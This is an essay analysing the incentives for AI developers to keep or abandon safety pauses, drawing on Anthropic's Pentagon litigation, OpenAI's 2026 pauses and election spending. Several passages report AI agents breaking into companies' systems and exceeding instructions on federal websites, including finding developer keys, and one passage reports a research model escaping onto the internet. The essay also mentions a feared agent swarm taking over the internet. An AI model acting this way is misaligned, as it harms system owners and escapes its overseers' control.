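Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties in March and on August 27 ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment. To win, the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and she decided that it had failed to show this.

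Lin relied partly on how officials behaved. Nobody in the department recorded any concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. In the memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here." The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude and switch it off during an operation. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, which any AI developer could do.

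On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design," according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The same court had stressed in April that it was reluctant to overrule the military during an active conflict.

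The disagreement about motive matters to other developers. If Lin is right, a developer could keep a limit on military use and avoid the worst penalties by not arguing about it in public. If the appeals court is right, the limit alone is enough reason to exclude the developer. The motive can't be determined from the timing, because Amodei announced his refusal and criticized the department's demand in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier tied the penalties to the contract terms, which is some evidence that the limits themselves mattered, but the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks.

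Neither ruling would require the department to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor, but she objected to everything officials did beyond that.

As of November, the appeals court case was still open. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but it can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

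### Limits on use are not a pause

The dispute was about limits on how a customer could use an existing model. Anthropic did not halt the training or release of any model, and it was still negotiating to supply the military after Hegseth blacklisted it.

Officials would probably object to a pause for different reasons. Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions. That complaint would not apply to a developer that stops training its next model, because stopping doesn't restrict how the military uses the models it already has. But a pause would slow AI development, which the administration cares about more than any single contract. Officials could also adapt Katsas's argument and say that a developer that might stop work at any time is an unreliable supplier.

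The dispute is therefore good evidence of how far officials will go against a developer that refuses a direct demand, since they even threatened its private customers. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a pause, because nobody in the government had asked Anthropic to avoid or end one.

### What Trump and Sacks said about slowing down

The best evidence of the administration's view on slowing AI development comes from September 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the leaders of several labs, including Amodei, were calling for a slower pace.

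In Ireland on September 13, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen," and added, "Whoever wins AI wins."

Basu reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, told the labs to slow themselves down if they really thought AI was moving too fast, rather than use the government to slow their competitors. Some of Trump's other allies in Silicon Valley suspected that the labs wanted rules that would protect their lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, agreed with Sacks that the labs could slow down without Congress and rejected an emergency moratorium.

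Sacks has a point about sincerity. A company that thinks its next model is dangerous can stop working on it today, and continuing while asking for a law gives people reason to doubt its sincerity. His argument is weaker as a policy. If only one developer slows down, it loses customers and another developer builds the dangerous model a little later. A developer could therefore honestly want a rule for everyone and still be unwilling to stop alone.

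If officials share Sacks's view, they don't object to a voluntary pause, so they have no obvious reason to reward a company for ending one. But Sacks had already left his post when he expressed that view, and he may have found it easy to tell a company to slow down because he didn't expect it to. No developer has yet paused for many months, so the administration's response to a long pause is unknown.

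### The accord of September 29

Two weeks later Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where he and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. OpenAI was in the middle of its second safety pause when its president, Greg Brockman, signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

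None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a dangerous model, and the accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though its text says the measures might eventually become law.

At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly. This was probably not a reward for signing, because he had supported them from the start. Some of the guests had also given him other reasons to favor them. For example, Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

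Trump then set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force started work in October by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

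The accord had no dates, so in early December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary.

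These are the same kind of commitment as the diversity promises of 2020, though hiring an auditor by a fixed date is at least easy to check. But this government asked for these promises and published them. A company that ignored them would embarrass the officials who decide on its contracts, whereas dropping a diversity goal pleased those officials. The administration is evidently willing to support safety measures as long as they do not slow AI developers down.

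### How divided voters and politicians are

The public is more cautious about AI than the president is. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But people who want slower AI may not punish a company that speeds up, just as most shoppers who liked diversity programs kept shopping at stores that dropped them.

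The November 2026 elections were the first general elections in which AI groups spent heavily. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI. Groups that favor regulation or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, and groups that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million. AI companies and their leaders gave to both sides. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network, which opposes most regulation and wants one federal law to override state laws.

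| Group | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races, won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Among the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make AI industry money a liability | All of the candidates they opposed lost |

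The last two groups claim to have defeated all 11 candidates they opposed, but both opposed the same Ohio Republican, Jon Husted, so the total is ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing toward Democrats.

The results by party suggest that the wave mattered more. Public First supported candidates from both parties who favored AI safety, and its Democrats won while nearly all its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry's network. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI regulation, Singer should have done better than other Republicans, but there is little sign that he did.

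In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two issues and did not measure which side voters were on. Local ballot measures are clearer evidence of their views on data centers, since voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But people may oppose a data center because of their electricity bills or the noise, and have no opinion about whether OpenAI should pause a training run.

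Republican politicians do not all support Trump on this. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development." A pro-AI group spent about $1 million to help him anyway, and he lost. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating whether AI threatens human existence, and Senator John Thune of South Dakota was working with a Democrat on a bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks.

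Democrats are divided too. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider who said, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI development. More business-friendly Democrats want to set the pace of development rather than ban it, and others want to start with disclosure rules like those in California and New York.

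At the start of October, days after the White House lunch, industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress, according to Gold (2026) in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. Irwin and colleagues expect the new Congress to investigate the companies' hacking incidents and their relationship with the Trump White House. Such investigations would make it riskier for officials to trade favors with a developer in private. But Trump can veto any AI bill until January 2029, and his appointees will still choose which models the government buys.

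## Would a developer gain by abandoning a safety pause?

Verizon gave up its diversity programs on May 15, 2025, and the FCC approved its merger the next day. For a frontier developer to gain in the same way by abandoning a safety pause, five things would have to be true:

1. The developer promised the pause to an audience that valued it.
2. People who want faster AI came to control things the developer needs.
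3. Those people notice the pause and object to it.
4. They would reward the developer for ending it.
5. No other audience would impose a larger loss.

Verizon's case fits all five premises fairly well, if the end of a threat counts as a reward. For AI developers, the first two are mostly true, there is almost no evidence yet for the third and fourth, and whether the fifth holds depends heavily on staff. Even if some of the premises are false, a developer could still profit from ending a pause because it could sell its next model sooner. The premises concern only whether politics would add to that profit.

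### Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

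Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first, the company could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have to press the US government to regulate.

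On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The table compares the old terms with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes too dangerous for the existing protections | Pause development and release | No general duty to pause |
| A rival is about to reach the same level with weaker protections | Anthropic may lower its own | No duty to wait |
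| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Pause, under the general rule | Delay until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models can show that they are safe | Pause, under the general rule | Delay until it matches their safety |

The two remaining duties to delay apply only in rare conditions. A "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The first duty also applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to get when several companies are close in capability. But Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

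Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It conceded that this had not happened yet. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

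Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. By 2026 the promise was closer to requiring a sacrifice, and governments had not adopted regulation that might have held its rivals to the same standard. Companies often dropped diversity goals at a similar point, when the deadline was near and conditions had become less favorable.

The first premise is therefore true, with a qualification. Some people valued the promise enough to complain when Anthropic dropped it, and said the company had let them believe it was more binding than it was. But people who already doubted the promise had less to lose when Anthropic withdrew it. Williams and Freund, for example, had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would not follow.

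Anthropic also withdrew the promise before any model had triggered it. That is easier than ending a pause already under way, because the public has no particular danger to worry about and the developer doesn't have to explain why a model that was unsafe last week is safe now.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the government's response

The second premise is that people who want faster AI came to control things the developer needs. Anthropic and OpenAI first published their frameworks in 2023, under Biden. Since January 2025 they have faced an administration that wants AI built quickly and has wide discretion over federal contracts and export licenses. Events followed the same order with the diversity promises of 2020. However, OpenAI began both of its pauses after this administration took office, so it evidently did not expect officials to punish it heavily for them.

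OpenAI's advance promise to pause explains only part of its first pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the two-week halt in training was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The promise explains the slowdown on Astra, which OpenAI announced on August 7 because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities.

A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The article reported no objection from the administration, which was then working on its own process for evaluating models before release, so it did not oppose every delay.

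The second pause, which followed a research model's escape onto the internet, ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Midway through, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On September 28, the company delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

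Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." He was talking about national policy, shortly after a meeting with the Chinese president, and Condon reports no criticism of OpenAI. The company had also just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. An official who demanded a quick restart that week would have looked careless.

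The government therefore noticed both pauses, but there is no public record that it objected to either. That counts against the third premise, but only for short pauses that follow an embarrassing incident. A six-month halt to prevent something that has not happened yet would give officials more to object to, and they might also worry more about China catching up.

### Whether officials would reward the end of a pause

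Neither case supports the fourth premise. Anthropic published its weaker policy on the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use of Claude. Three days later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Officials could easily have rewarded Anthropic for giving up its promise to pause, but they instead imposed severe penalties over a different issue.

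Anthropic was probably not trying to appease the Pentagon, even though the new policy came out on the same day as the meeting. The policy was a complete rewrite with a new system of public reports, which the company could hardly have drafted in response to a meeting that day, and Anthropic kept the two limits that Hegseth wanted removed.

This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither Hegseth nor anyone else in government had asked Anthropic to change its position on pauses, and Hegseth may not have known that it did. By contrast, the FCC's chairman had written to Verizon about its diversity programs and threatened to block mergers, so everyone involved knew what Verizon was giving up and why.

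OpenAI also received no visible official favor when it restarted its training on October 1. It had signed Trump's safety accord two days earlier, while the pause was still on, so it apparently did not need to restart to stay on good terms with the White House. Trump's former adviser David Sacks believes that worried labs should slow themselves down, a view that also gives officials little reason to reward a company for speeding up.

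Officials also lack a convenient way to put pressure on AI developers. The FCC could approve or delay each company's pending merger. Frontier developers need many things from the government, but in 2026 they did not need its permission to train or release a model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a federal review of new models, but the review is voluntary and the government has not published its details. If Congress or the administration made it compulsory, officials could hold up one developer's model while letting a rival's through. The review, a safety measure, would then give them roughly the power over AI releases that the FCC has over telecom mergers, and they could use it to encourage or punish caution.

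### The audiences developers now address

Amodei's recent essays help show whose reaction a developer worries about. On September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower progress in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

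His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing alone. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

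The first step is the only one Anthropic could later abandon by itself. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training," and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders cannot check what a company believes, so this promise is much weaker than the one Anthropic withdrew in February.

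On the second step, Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Officials could therefore help developers by allowing a joint pause, as well as by rewarding a developer that ends one. In the diversity case, the government had no comparable favor to offer a company that kept its programs.

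*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that other major developers backed Amodei's essay but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this response a rare moment of agreement among competitors while other forces push for acceleration. Some conservatives were hostile, and the editorial *Hey Dario* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026) called Amodei probably the most annoying chief executive in the country. One editorial is little evidence of what conservatives in general think. A developer that sells mainly to businesses also has less to fear from conservative anger than Bud Light did.

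Of a developer's audiences, staff probably have the most power to punish it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, supported being able to slow down but did not ask for an immediate pause.

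Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. He was guessing, and the article does not give the reasons for the departures. But AI researchers can quit in protest more easily than most of the employees who lost a diversity program, because rival developers pay enormous sums for experienced people. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. His account flatters the company he runs, but it fits the fierce competition for staff among developers.

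Investors may push the other way. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in 2026, and a company trying to impress new shareholders will not want its next product on hold. Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions," since he was not worried enough to delay going public. But investors would lose a lot if a reckless restart led to a disaster, so they have some reason to want a pause to work.

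The best direct evidence for the fifth premise is how little Anthropic visibly lost after February. Some people trusted it less, but its valuation rose during its dispute with the Pentagon, and by September it was leading the calls for caution. The next developer to withdraw a promise might lose even less, because people would be less surprised. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. But all of this concerns a promise withdrawn in advance. No developer has yet openly restarted a dangerous training run before meeting its own conditions, and staff who could tolerate a policy revision might well resign over such a restart.

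### How a pause differs from a diversity program

Ending a diversity program saves a large company very little money. Ending a pause lets a developer train and sell its main product, which would be profitable even if it won no favor with the government. This makes a pause harder to keep than a diversity goal, and it makes government favor a less important reason to abandon one. A government that wanted developers to go faster could often wait for them to end the pause on their own.

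Rivals also gain while a safety pause lasts, whereas Costco did not fall behind Walmart in groceries by keeping its diversity program. When OpenAI disclosed its first pause in August, Anthropic had just announced that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Anthropic may have been right, but for those weeks it was the kind of competitor it had worried about in February. The damage from falling behind probably grows faster than the length of the pause. A developer with a three-month lead can stop for one month and still be first, but if it stops for four months it falls to second and may lose customers permanently.

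After Executive Order 14173, a contractor that kept its diversity goals risked a fraud claim, so dropping them reduced its legal risk. No federal rule makes it risky to pause AI training, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers a modest legal reason to keep their safety promises. Since January 2026, it has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They also may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

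SB 53 does not require anyone to pause, however, and developers can change their frameworks whenever they like. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore delete a promise to pause, restart training the next day and publish its justification weeks later. It would break the law only if it restarted while the promise was still in the framework.

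Even that may overstate what the law covers, because both companies keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's commitment to pause is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company says covers practices that sometimes go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for compliance, and Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not part of the framework that the law requires a developer to follow, although a false public statement about it could still be illegal.

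Finally, the harm from ending a pause may be permanent. A company that drops a hiring goal can adopt it again after the next election, although the people it did not hire have still lost something. If an unsafe model escapes or helps someone build a weapon, nobody can undo the harm. In its policy, Anthropic considers whether AI systems could carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

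A developer will not fully account for this harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that restarting early would earn a company $3 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so restarting is bad for society. But if the company is worth $200 billion, that is the most its owners can lose, so their expected loss is only $2 billion. Restarting therefore gives them an expected net gain of $1 billion.

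### Two hypothetical cases

The formula introduced earlier, R = S + E + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − kᵢ), also gives a developer's gain from ending a pause before the conditions for ending it are met. S is now mostly the sales and the lead that the developer recovers. E is negative because a restart adds legal risk instead of removing it. In both hypothetical cases below, the government favors speed. The public is divided in case A and supports the pause in case B. All the numbers are invented.

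| Part of the sum | A: divided public | B: public supports the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and lead recovered, S | 3 | 3 |
| Legal risk added, E | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Government, w(p − k) | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 |
| Staff, w(p − k) | 1 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.5 | 1 × (−1 − 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Public, w(p − k) | 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 | 1 × (−2 − 0.5) = −2.5 |
| Gain from ending the pause, R | 1.5 | −0.5 |

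The developer in case A gains by restarting. The government's favor increases that gain, but the developer would still gain 0.5 if the government were neutral. In the earlier diversity example, by contrast, the company would have kept its promise if the government's preference had not changed.

In case B the developer does slightly better to keep the pause. If S grows by 0.5 for every month that rivals pull further ahead, R rises to 0 after one month and to 1 after three. The same developer might sincerely keep a two-week pause and abandon a long one, without anyone changing their opinion of it. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days are therefore weak evidence about longer ones.

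The result also depends on whether the public acts on its views. If customers and voters in case B feel just as strongly but matter half as much to the developer, R rises to 0.75 and the developer restarts. US polls in late 2026 resemble case B, but if people act on their views as rarely as most shoppers acted on theirs about diversity, the developer's situation is closer to case A.

If staff approval mattered twice as much, the developer in case A would only break even by abandoning the pause. This is quite possible at a company whose most valuable assets are a few hundred researchers, but only if many of them threaten to leave over the same decision. They would be more likely to do that if they could see that the company had broken a clear promise.

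### What would make a pause last longer

A developer could state in advance what will make it pause and what will let it resume. This had some effect at OpenAI, which slowed work on Astra without waiting for proof that the model had reached the "Critical" level. Written conditions also give staff something specific to cite when they argue with executives.

But a company that writes its own conditions for a pause can also rewrite them. When OpenAI disclosed its first pause in August, it was already rewriting the framework that required the pause. Most of that framework dated from 2023, and the rewrite may well have made it stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on whoever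 wants to continue, which is better than waiting for someone to prove danger. But OpenAI called full "safety cases" an aspiration, and it made its own confidence the condition for ending the September pause.

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay suggest a more durable condition, in which each developer promises to hold back as long as its rivals do. This promise is easier to keep because nobody falls behind. But it works only if each company can tell what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

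Outside verification would help with this. Evaluators who work inside a company could tell rivals, staff and the public whether a pause is real and whether its conditions have been met. The public seems to have learned of the September pause only after almost half of it had passed. Press reports presented it as a decision made on September 25, but OpenAI later said it began on September 20. An early restart could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

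Karpf doubts that evaluators can do this job. Amodei notes that banks have government supervisors in their offices, but Karpf points out that they are there because the law requires it and the government can impose large fines. A voluntary evaluator would earn much less than the people it watches and might hope to be hired by the company. Karpf expects evaluators to end up like the auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to stop a restart, since they have no power to do so, but a weaker objection to having them report one, provided they can publish without the company's permission. Verification mainly raises the penalty for breaking a promise, because more people find out, but the company still loses sales by keeping it.

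If the law required every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions, a developer that restarted early would face fines or a court order, and one that complied would not lose ground to domestic rivals. Foreign developers could still continue, which is one reason Amodei's plan has a third step. By November he was proposing federal legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law would also address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise. But Trump could veto it until January 2029, so for now California's weaker law is the closest thing to a legal duty to pause.

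A duty to pause would also be more secure in a statute than in an executive order. Federal contractors had to take affirmative action for about 60 years, much longer than most companies kept the promises they made in 2020. But that duty rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked on his second day in office. He could not revoke Title VII, because Congress had passed it. If a president created a duty to pause by executive order, a successor from the other party could revoke it after the next election, while a statute would normally last until both chambers of Congress voted to change it.
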